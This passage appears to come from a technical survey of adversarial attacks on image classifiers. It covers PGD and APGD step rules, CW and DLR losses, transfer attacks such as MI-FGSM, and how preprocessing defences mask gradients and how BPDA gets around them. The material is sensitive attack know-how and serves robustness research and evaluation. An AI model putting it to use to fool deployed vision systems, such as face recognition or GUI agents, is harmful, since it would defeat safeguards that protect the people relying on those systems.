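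In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) tried to get the benefit of restarts with less computation by making the step size random. They reported better results than standard PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation.

### Why more steps may not help

Successful attacks usually take few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and needed a median of three steps. On 12 adversarially robust models, the median was two or three steps for the images they attacked successfully. A few images took far more, which is why the usual advice is to run at least 1,000 steps.

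On images that resisted the attack, it often cycled through the same points, as in the worked example. Each step of a fixed-step attack without momentum or randomness depends only on the current position, so an attack that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same path. Stopping at the first repeat therefore gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. Stopping early saved about 90% of the gradient computations on four of the five ImageNet models, but less than 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models.

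In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. Since every entry was +1 or −1, this means about 15% of the signs flipped from one step to the next. The two-value example shows the mechanism correctly, but its cycle is in the interior of the budget, whereas all the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed were on the boundary. They suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional budget lies close to its boundary.

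### The sign against the raw gradient

Textbook projected gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient itself, η∇_x L, whereas the attacks above add α sign(∇_x L). *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives the usual convention for PGD, which uses the sign under a max-norm budget and the normalised gradient under a Euclidean one, as in the one-step attacks. Both remove the overall scale of the gradient, but the sign also removes differences in magnitude between pixels.

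Removing the gradient's scale makes the attack much easier to set up. If the loss is multiplied by one millionth, a sign attack follows the same path, while a raw-gradient attack with the same η barely moves. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they simplify the choice of step size. A step of 2/255 means two levels per pixel on any network.

Taking the sign also moves low-gradient pixels to the edge of the budget in fewer steps. Suppose two pixel values have constant gradients of 3 and 0.1, and the budget is 8/255. With η = 0.01, raw gradient steps bring the first value to the edge in 2 steps and the second in 32. Sign steps of 0.01 bring both to the edge in 4 steps.

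The cost is that the step never shrinks by itself. In the worked example, raw steps with η = 0.1 move a from 0 to 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196, closing in on 0.25 without overshooting, because the gradient fades near the saddle. Sign steps keep their full length and bounce. (The raw attack is stuck on the same diagonal, so it needs a random start just as much.)

Discarding magnitude also amplifies numerical noise. Backpropagation adds up many positive and negative terms, and when these should cancel exactly, rounding can leave a tiny remainder with an arbitrary sign. A remainder of 10⁻¹² has almost no effect on a raw gradient step, but a sign step moves that pixel by the full α. This hardly matters for a few irrelevant pixels. If the whole gradient consists of such remainders, however, the attack produces perturbations that are little better than random noise but are still full-size, so the problem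 can't be detected from their size.

### Choosing the loss

A very confident network can produce just such a useless gradient. For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient in terms of the logits z:

∇_x L = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit is about 17 above a single competing logit, and the first term disappears. The other terms also disappear once the gap is large enough.

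A network can reach this state without being more robust. Multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 leaves every predicted label unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

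One alternative is the loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed, now usually called the CW loss, which skips the softmax and compares logits directly:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here too. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence by dividing by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, z_(1) and z_(3):

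DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the CW loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the CW loss to −30 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. The DLR formula needs at least three classes.

A targeted version replaces the largest logit among the incorrect classes with the logit of the target class t. It also changes the denominator to z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. With the original denominator, the loss would be constant whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, because the numerator and denominator would cancel.

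### Automatic step sizes

Auto-PGD (APGD), from the same paper, leaves the attacker only the number of steps to choose. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry any value from one edge of the budget to the other, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines its answer later. APGD halves the step if either of these holds:

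- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. It also carries over some of its previous movement. If z is where an ordinary step from x_t would land, the new point is

x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1})

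after clipping.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for max-norm robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. The table gives average robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) for APGD and for the version of PGD that was most often the strongest.

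| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step-size rule. Moving from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, while moving from PGD to APGD lowered it by 1 to 2. The averages for CW and DLR are close, but on individual models CW was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

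APGD lost mostly on models with obfuscated gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. A step this large moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its permitted range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region instead of following a slope.

Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage. They compared APGD with fixed-step attacks on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, using cross-entropy loss throughout. The fixed-step attacks gave lower robust accuracy on five models, by 0.2 to 11.5 points, and APGD gave lower accuracy on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

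Some of those margins are hard to explain. The fixed-step results on CIFAR-10 were within 3 points of the published AutoAttack figures, and AutoAttack includes two forms of APGD, so APGD's 11-point deficit on one of those models may partly reflect how it was run or the use of cross-entropy alone. Croce and Hein tested many more models and three losses, so their result is the better guide to average performance. The newer paper supports a more modest practical conclusion, which it also states, that the faster fixed-step attack should be run first and slower ones used on the images that are still classified correctly.

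PGD and APGD are both in current use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates its models with AutoAttack, which includes APGD.

### Variants for attacking other models

In a transfer attack, I-FGSM can do worse than FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception v3, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels, and tried the resulting images on Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Ten steps of I-FGSM raised the rate on Inception v3 to 100% but lowered the rate on Inception v4 to 22.8%, and transfer got gradually worse as they added steps. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the iterations find weaknesses peculiar to one network's decision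 boundary.

Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum:

m_{t+1} = μ m_t + ∇_x L(x_t) / ‖∇_x L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α sign(m_{t+1}) )

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Gradients vary a lot in size between steps, and dividing by this sum stops one large gradient from dominating. The decay factor μ controls how long old gradients count. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, while μ = 1 weights all past steps equally. Transfer was best near μ = 1. With momentum, the success rate on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time.

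In the two-value example, five steps of 0.1 with μ = 1 carry the attack past the saddle to FGSM's point, (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 0. The accumulated sum outweighs the two later gradients that point back. Momentum can thus make the direction steadier while following the exact loss surface less closely. Dong and colleagues also point out that steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger Euclidean norm under the same max-norm budget, so part of the gain may come from using more of the budget.

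The Nesterov version, NI-FGSM, computes the gradient at x_t + αμm_t, roughly where momentum is about to take the image, so that the attack can correct its direction before the image gets there.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes DI-FGSM, which changes the image instead of the update rule. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack resizes the image to a random size and adds random padding, then computes the gradient through that transformation. This discourages perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions in one network. In a transfer test from Inception v3 to Inception v4, at a budget of 15 levels, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images, input diversity alone on 35.5%, momentum alone on 36.6%, and the two together on 63.9%.

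Attack results are difficult to compare across papers because each uses different images, networks and settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran more than a hundred attacks under common conditions. The attacks in the table were computed on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative ones. The third column averages their results for seven other networks with ordinary training.

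| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% | 40.6% |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 37.6% | 40.8% |
| Momentum with input diversity | 98.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 60.9% |

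VMI-FGSM adjusts the gradient using its average over nearby points. MEF searches for broad, flat regions of high loss, and OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations. Attacks that average over many points compute several gradients per step, so attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation.

In the benchmark, I-FGSM again transfers worse than a single FGSM step, as early work found, and the Nesterov look-ahead seems to add only a little to plain momentum. Researchers studying transfer now use the older variants mainly as components and baselines. Wang and colleagues use MI-FGSM as the default base for most other families of attack, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) still tests medical-imaging models with FGSM, PGD, I-FGSM and the momentum, Nesterov and variance-adjusted forms.

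The last column shows much smaller differences. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, so much of the roughly 40% success rate probably comes from images that the adversarially trained network misclassifies even without an attack. If so, most of these refinements barely affect the network, and only OPS makes a large difference.

Several newer variants restore some of the magnitude information that the sign discards, with mixed results. One takes larger steps on pixels with larger gradients, and raised I-FGSM's average on the seven other networks from 19.6% to 25.0%. Another, which replaces the sign with a smooth S-shaped function and adapts the step size, averaged 31.5%, below plain MI-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) rescales the momentum direction and reports better transfer than MI-FGSM at almost the same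 visibility. In the common benchmark, however, averaging and transforming inputs improve results far more than softening the sign does.

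## How preprocessing removes a perturbation and blocks the gradient

A preprocessor can interfere with an attack by erasing the perturbation on the forward pass, so that the classifier receives nearly the same input as it would have without the attack. It can also block the gradient on the backward pass, so that the attacker can't work out which perturbation to make. Erasing perturbations can make a system harder to fool, whereas blocking the gradient only makes the existing adversarial examples harder to find.

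Many preprocessing steps both remove part of the perturbation and interfere with the gradient, in very different proportions. Blurring an image removes fine detail but is differentiable, while rounding to 256 levels removes almost nothing and has no useful derivative.

### Photographs of adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues measured erasure on its own in their physical-world experiment. They attacked Inception v3 directly, without accounting for a camera, and printed the resulting images on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone and used QR codes in the corners of each page to extract the images. They deliberately left the lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled.

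To measure the damage they defined the destruction rate. It covers only the images on which the attack worked, meaning that the network classified the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly. For a transformation T, the rate is

d = (number of these images classified correctly after T) / (number of these images)

The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that printing and photographing destroyed, with budgets in pixel levels out of 255. The "confident" rows include only images on which the attack had already fooled the network with a confidence of at least 0.8.

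| Attack | Images | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| I-FGSM | Random | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Least likely, iterative | Random | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |
| FGSM | Confident | 49.5 | 32.4 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| I-FGSM | Confident | 80.8 | 77.5 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Least likely, iterative | Confident | 93.1 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 |

On the photographs, the three attacks rank in the same order at every budget, and that order reverses the usual one. At a budget of 16 levels, I-FGSM reduced accuracy on the digital images to 28.4% and FGSM reduced it to 36.3%, but on the photographs accuracy was 49.0% under I-FGSM and 36.4% under FGSM. Each experiment started from only 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

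Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of iterative perturbations, which depend on fine adjustments between exact pixel values that a camera doesn't preserve. The results for the confident images support this explanation. These images survived better than random images under FGSM but worse under I-FGSM. The iterations seem to have produced the extra confidence through the kind of detail that printing destroys.

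A follow-up experiment tested simpler transformations one at a time, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16 levels. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples, presumably because these changes rescale the perturbation without altering its pattern. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every example.

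All these rates come from attacks that ignored the transformation. An attacker who planned for it could probably do better, so Kurakin and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that read a screenshot and output the coordinates to click. Either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur reduced the success of its untargeted attack on one model, OS-Atlas, from 75.07% to below 21%. JPEG also reduced the model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%. *MissClick* likewise cautions that these results don't establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

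#### Moving the perturbation

A preprocessor can also defeat a perturbation by moving it. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed cropping and rescaling as a defence because attacks rely on the position of the perturbation.

Face recognition systems routinely preprocess images by finding and cropping the face before comparing it with others. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked a recognition model whose weights they knew, but varied the face detector. LowKey, an iterative sign attack, evaded recognition on every image when the attacker and the system used the same detector. When the attacker used the Centerface detector and the system used OpenCV's, the success rate was 22%. Changing the interpolation method used for resizing made little difference.

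Croft and colleagues recovered some of the loss by computing the attack over a random mixture of crops and resizings. This raised the success rate of LowKey examples made with a third detector, MTCNN, from 66% to 90% against the OpenCV system.

### Saving the attack in eight bits

Saving an adversarial image to a file can erase small changes before the image reaches the target. Attackers compute the perturbation in real numbers, but *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that JPEG, PNG and BMP files store whole numbers. (TIFF and OpenEXR files can hold fractions, but machine-learning systems seldom use them.) Since the original pixel values are whole numbers, rounding to the nearest whole number deletes any change smaller than 0.5, or about 0.002 on the [0, 1] scale.

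An attacker who rounds after every step may never change the image. Ten steps of 0.4 levels add up to a change of 4 levels if the attacker rounds only at the end, but rounding after each step undoes that step before the next one.

Rounding can also make a perturbation exceed the budget. With ε = 0.03, FGSM moves each value by 7.65 levels, so a value of 100 becomes 107.65 or 92.35. Rounding to the nearest level gives 108 or 92, a change of 8 levels, which is slightly over the budget. Dropping the fraction gives 107 or 92, so upward changes shrink and downward ones grow.

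Carlini and Wagner thought the problem minor. Rounding their finished images slightly reduced the quality, and they could always repair the attack by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel at a time. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found much larger losses. They ran 20 published attack and verification tools with default settings and checked the results before and after conversion to whole levels. Fourteen tools lost some successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows five of the attacks.

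| Attack | Data | Success in real numbers | Success in whole levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| I-FGSM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |

Rounding barely affects the sign attacks. I-FGSM lost nothing because it moves in one-level steps, so every intermediate image is already a valid file. FGSM lost a little because its budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, and the loss disappeared when Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76/255. PGD fits this pattern less well because its random start puts the values at fractional levels.

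The attacks that rounding weakened look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. As *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains, such an attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, and rounding can push the image back over it. An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget usually ends further from the boundary, so rounding is less likely to undo it.

An attacker can also do better than plain rounding. Zhu and colleagues round each value in the direction of the gradient, so 107.4 becomes 108 if a higher value raises the loss. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of roundings as a separate optimisation problem. Even if each value can only be rounded to the whole number just above or below it, a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 possible roundings, and some fool the classifier much better than others.

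### Coarser rounding

Some defences round far more coarsely, in the hope of removing perturbations altogether. With k permitted values and pixels between 0 and 1, this bit-depth reduction is

g(x)_i = ⌊(k − 1) x_i + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Three bits per value gives k = 8.

Whether this helps depends on the pixel values. With k = 2, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest become 1. Under a budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only values between 0.2 and 0.8. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the defence erases most of the perturbation.

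Pixel values in photographs occur across the whole range. With k = 8, the permitted values are about 36 levels apart, with seven cut-offs between them. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels could push about 44% of them across a cut-off. Rounding would amplify the perturbation at those pixels to about 36 levels, more than four times the budget, and erase it at the rest.

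In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested both cases with an attack that replaces the missing gradient with the gradient of a smooth approximation of the rounding. The networks in the table had ordinary training, and the largest allowed perturbation was 0.3 for MNIST and 2 levels for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Permitted values | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
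|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |

On CIFAR-10, each small gain in robustness came with a large loss of accuracy, and this tradeoff largely remained when the permitted values were chosen to suit the data. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues could not only test the defense but also compute guarantees that hold against any attack within a given budget, so at least part of that gain is real.

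### What a zero gradient does to the attack

The 32-value row for CIFAR-10 shows how far blocking can mislead. Because rounding makes the whole input gradient zero, and sign(0) = 0, FGSM computes

x′ = x + ε sign(0) = x

and returns the clean image. The measured robust accuracy is therefore the clean accuracy, 94.40%, when Chen and colleagues' attack shows that the true figure is at most 4.51%.

When the gradient is zero, taking more steps doesn't help. I-FGSM starts at the clean image and stays there. PGD returns its random starting point, so it only tests the network against random noise, which rarely fools it. The momentum attack MI-FGSM divides zero by zero when it normalises the gradient, which may cause a numerical error unless the program guards against it. Raising the perturbation budget ε doesn't help FGSM either, because ε is multiplied by zero.

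Other common steps behave differently:

| Step | Derivative with respect to the input | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, bit-depth reduction | Zero, except at the jumps | Zero |
| Threshold (1 above a cut-off, 0 below) | Zero, except at the cut-off | Zero |
| Argmax (the position of the largest entry) | Zero, except at ties | Zero or an error |
| Median filter | 1 for the pixel that supplies the median, 0 for the others | A usable but patchy gradient |
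| Blur, or resizing by averaging | The averaging weights | A usable gradient |
| Cropping | 1 for the pixels kept, 0 for the rest | A usable gradient |
| Any step run in an outside library | Often perfectly smooth | None |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so it erases isolated changes well. It passes the gradient to the pixel that supplied the middle value. That pixel can change as the attack proceeds, so an attacker has to recompute the gradient often.

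Resizing is nearly universal, because most models take inputs of a fixed size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of VGG19 and ResNet, two families of image networks that take 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose the system shrinks an image from 1,120 by 1,120 by copying every fifth pixel in each direction. Only 4% of the original pixels affect the result. The gradient for the other 96% is zero, which is accurate here because changing those pixels has no effect. An attacker can alter only the pixels that are copied, which can produce an image that looks like one picture at full size and another when shrunk.

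Cropping is just as simple when the crop is fixed. In a face recognition system, though, the crop box depends on the image, which an attack misses if it treats the box as fixed. When Croft and colleagues reran the same detector on images attacked with LowKey, the box moved slightly, and the average similarity between the attacked face and the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The attacker wants this similarity to be as low as possible, so the small shift in the box undid a good part of the attack, even though the attacker knew the whole system.

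Preprocessing in an outside library can block the gradient even when the operation is easy to differentiate, as blurring is. PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, records the operations it performs and works backwards through that record to compute gradients. If a program blurs the image in another library and reads the result back in, the record starts only at the blurred image, so the attacker gets an error or no gradient. Rewriting the blur in PyTorch restores the gradient without approximation.

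A gradient of zeros is harder to notice than an error, because the attack runs to the end and the model appears robust. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes an automatic check that flags an input in either case.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Researchers use "gradient masking" for any defence that lacks useful gradients. Zero and missing gradients are the simplest cases, but the term also covers networks whose gradients become misleading through training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily removes useful gradients, and they distinguish three kinds.

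**Shattered gradients** are gradients that are missing or incorrect. Rounding causes them, and numerical instability can too. A defence that uses only differentiable operations can also shatter gradients by accident, if following the computed gradient doesn't raise the loss overall.

**Stochastic gradients** arise when the defence adds randomness to the network or the preprocessing. The attacker computes a correct gradient for one random draw, but the system then uses a different one. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. To counter this, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

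**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long computations, typically a preprocessor that runs a neural network many times and feeds each output into the next run. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages. If each of 150 stages halves the gradient, the product is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit floating point stores as zero. If each stage doubles it, the product overflows after 128 stages.

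A single defence can block the gradient in more than one way. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, is both random and non-differentiable. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and it also produced exploding gradients because it divided by numbers very close to zero.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

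## Replacing the gradient on the backward pass

When a preprocessor g has no usable derivative, an attacker can still backpropagate from the loss to z = g(x) and lacks only the factor ∂z_j/∂x_i. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, uses the derivative of a smooth approximation of g in its place.

### The straight-through estimator

The simplest smooth function to use is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Researchers trained networks with this substitution before anyone used it in attacks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, wanted units that switch on and off so that a network could skip unneeded computation. Each unit outputs 1 with probability σ and 0 otherwise, where σ is the sigmoid of the unit's input a. The output jumps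 between two values, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation can't train the layers before it.

One of their solutions takes the gradient at the unit's output and copies it straight to the input, as if the unit were the identity. They credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and called it the straight-through estimator. For comparison, they also derived the exact gradient of the average loss over the unit's random choices:

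∂E[L]/∂a = σ(1 − σ)[L(1) − L(0)]

Here L(1) and L(0) are the losses with the unit on and off. If a = 0, L(1) = 3 and L(0) = 1, the exact gradient is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the loss changes linearly between the two outputs, the straight-through estimate is 2, which is four times too large but has the correct sign. Bengio and colleagues call the estimator biased and warn that even the sign can be wrong when the gradient passes through several such layers. A sign attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so errors in size alone do not affect it.

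Athalye and colleagues applied the same shortcut to preprocessors whose output stays close to their input. If g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 for each pixel with respect to itself and 0 with respect to every other pixel. Then

∇_x L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), computed at z = g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's input gradient at the preprocessed image, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

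The name is slightly ambiguous. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the plain identity replacement from an estimator that has a firmer basis in probability and is designed for random on-off units. Work on attacks uses the name to mean the identity replacement.

### A rounding example

Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

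s = z_1 − 2z_2 + 0.6

The classifier assigns class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The preprocessor rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so for the input x = (0.55, 0.40) the classifier receives (0.50, 0.50). The score is 0.10, so the label is A.

The true gradient through the rounding is zero. The straight-through estimator ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gives the classifier's own gradient, (1, −2). To lower the score, the attacker moves the input against the sign of this gradient, in the direction (−1, +1).

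| Budget | Changed input | Score without rounding | Rounded input | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.35 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | (0.40, 0.55) | −0.10 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | (0.35, 0.60) | −0.25 | (0.25, 0.50) | −0.15 |

At a budget of 0.15, the attack changes the label of the unrounded classifier but not the rounded one. A better gradient wouldn't help, because the attacker can lower the rounded score only by pushing the first value below 0.375 or the second above 0.625, and a change of 0.15 is too small to do either. At a budget of 0.20, the first value falls below 0.375 and both classifiers give the wrong label.

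Rounding makes this input harder to attack but others easier. At (0.38, 0.40), the attacker needs a budget of more than 0.06 to change the unrounded label. With rounding, a budget just over 0.005 is enough, because the first value is right next to a cut-off.

### The general algorithm

BPDA allows any smooth approximation h in place of the identity. One step of a sign attack then works as follows:

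1. Run the true preprocessor on the current image to get z = g(x_t), then run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier to get u = ∇_z L.
3. Multiply by the derivative of the approximation, v_i = Σ_j u_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i, computed at x_t.
4. Set x_{t+1} = x_t + α sign(v), and clip to the budget and the range from 0 to 1.
5. Check the new image on the true pipeline, f(g(x_{t+1})).

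If h is the identity, the third step gives v = u. The method also works when the non-differentiable step is a layer inside the network. The attacker then replaces only that layer's derivative and backpropagates through the others as usual. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also help with a differentiable step whose true gradient is not useful.

In code, BPDA can take a single line. Machine-learning frameworks have a stop-gradient operator, which passes a value forwards unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The attacker replaces g(x) with

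h(x) + stop(g(x) − h(x))

The two h terms cancel on the forward pass, leaving g(x), and only the first term has a derivative on the backward pass. If h is the identity and the input is 0.55, the line computes 0.55 + (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.50, with a derivative of 1. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of straight-through construction outside security, to optimise simulations in which reactions occur at random. It reports that the gradients are biased but work well in its applications.

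#### Why the true step stays in the forward pass

Using h in both passes would be simpler, but the attacker would then be attacking a different system. Suppose the attacker in the rounding example drops the rounding, takes steps of 0.05, and stops at the first success. After three steps, the unrounded score is −0.10 and the attack stops, although the real system still outputs A. If the forward pass keeps the rounding, the score is still 0.10 after three steps, so the attacker takes a fourth and succeeds.

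The linear classifier in the example has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network's gradient depends on its input. Keeping g in the forward pass lets the attacker compute the gradient at the image the network will receive.

Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. They also found it many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros.

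### Why rough gradients are enough

As the attack with predicted gradients showed, a sign step keeps part of its gain even when many of its signs are wrong. To find out how much in general, let G_i be the true slope of the loss along pixel i, and let d_i be the sign that the attacker uses, either +1 or −1. The step is δ_i = εd_i, and its first-order gain is

ε Σ_i G_i d_i

Each pixel with the right sign adds ε|G_i|, and each pixel with the wrong sign subtracts it. Let p be the share of the total Σ_i |G_i| that belongs to pixels with the right sign. The right signs contribute p of the total and the wrong ones cancel 1 − p, so

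gain = ε Σ_i |G_i| × (2p − 1)

With p = 1, the attacker gets the full FGSM gain. With p = 0.6 the attacker keeps a fifth of it, and with p = 0.5 none. Below 0.5, the step lowers the loss. Because p weights pixels by their slopes, wrong signs on pixels with very small slopes barely reduce the gain.

Two experiments tested this on real networks. *Prior Convictions* (2018) gave a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates their correct signs and the others random signs. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so p is about 0.6. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of images after a single step. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) instead gave correct signs to the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients. Three networks, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each misclassified about 70% of images. An attack on a model that better resists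 the full gradient would tolerate fewer wrong signs.

#### What "slope" means for a step function

A rounding preprocessor makes every G_i zero, so the relevant slope is that of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over a small neighbourhood of the input.

Suppose g rounds to multiples of Δ, and add random noise spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 before the rounding. A value of 0.40, with Δ = 0.25, then lands anywhere from 0.275 to 0.525. It ends above the cut-off at 0.375, and rounds to 0.50, 60% of the time. Otherwise it rounds to 0.25. The average is

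0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40

which is the original value. This works for any starting value, so rounding averaged in this way is exactly the identity, and its derivative is exactly 1.

The straight-through estimator is therefore the true gradient of the smoothed score when the score is linear, and an approximation of it when the score comes from a network. Similarly, *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* reports that replacing the derivative of an on-off unit's threshold with that of a smooth S-shaped curve approximates the true gradient of a noisy network.

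The smoothed slope gives a direction for the attack but doesn't show whether the attack succeeds. In the rounding example, at a budget of 0.15, the smoothed score is −0.10 while the actual score is still 0.10.

#### When more steps help

Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. Extra steps help if the errors change from step to step. Suppose each step of ε/10 has a 60% chance of moving a pixel in the right direction, independently of the other steps. After many steps, with the total change clipped to ±ε, the pixel is on average about 0.8ε from its starting value in the right direction. The attacker then gets about 80% of the first-order gain, compared with an average of 20% from a single step of size ε.

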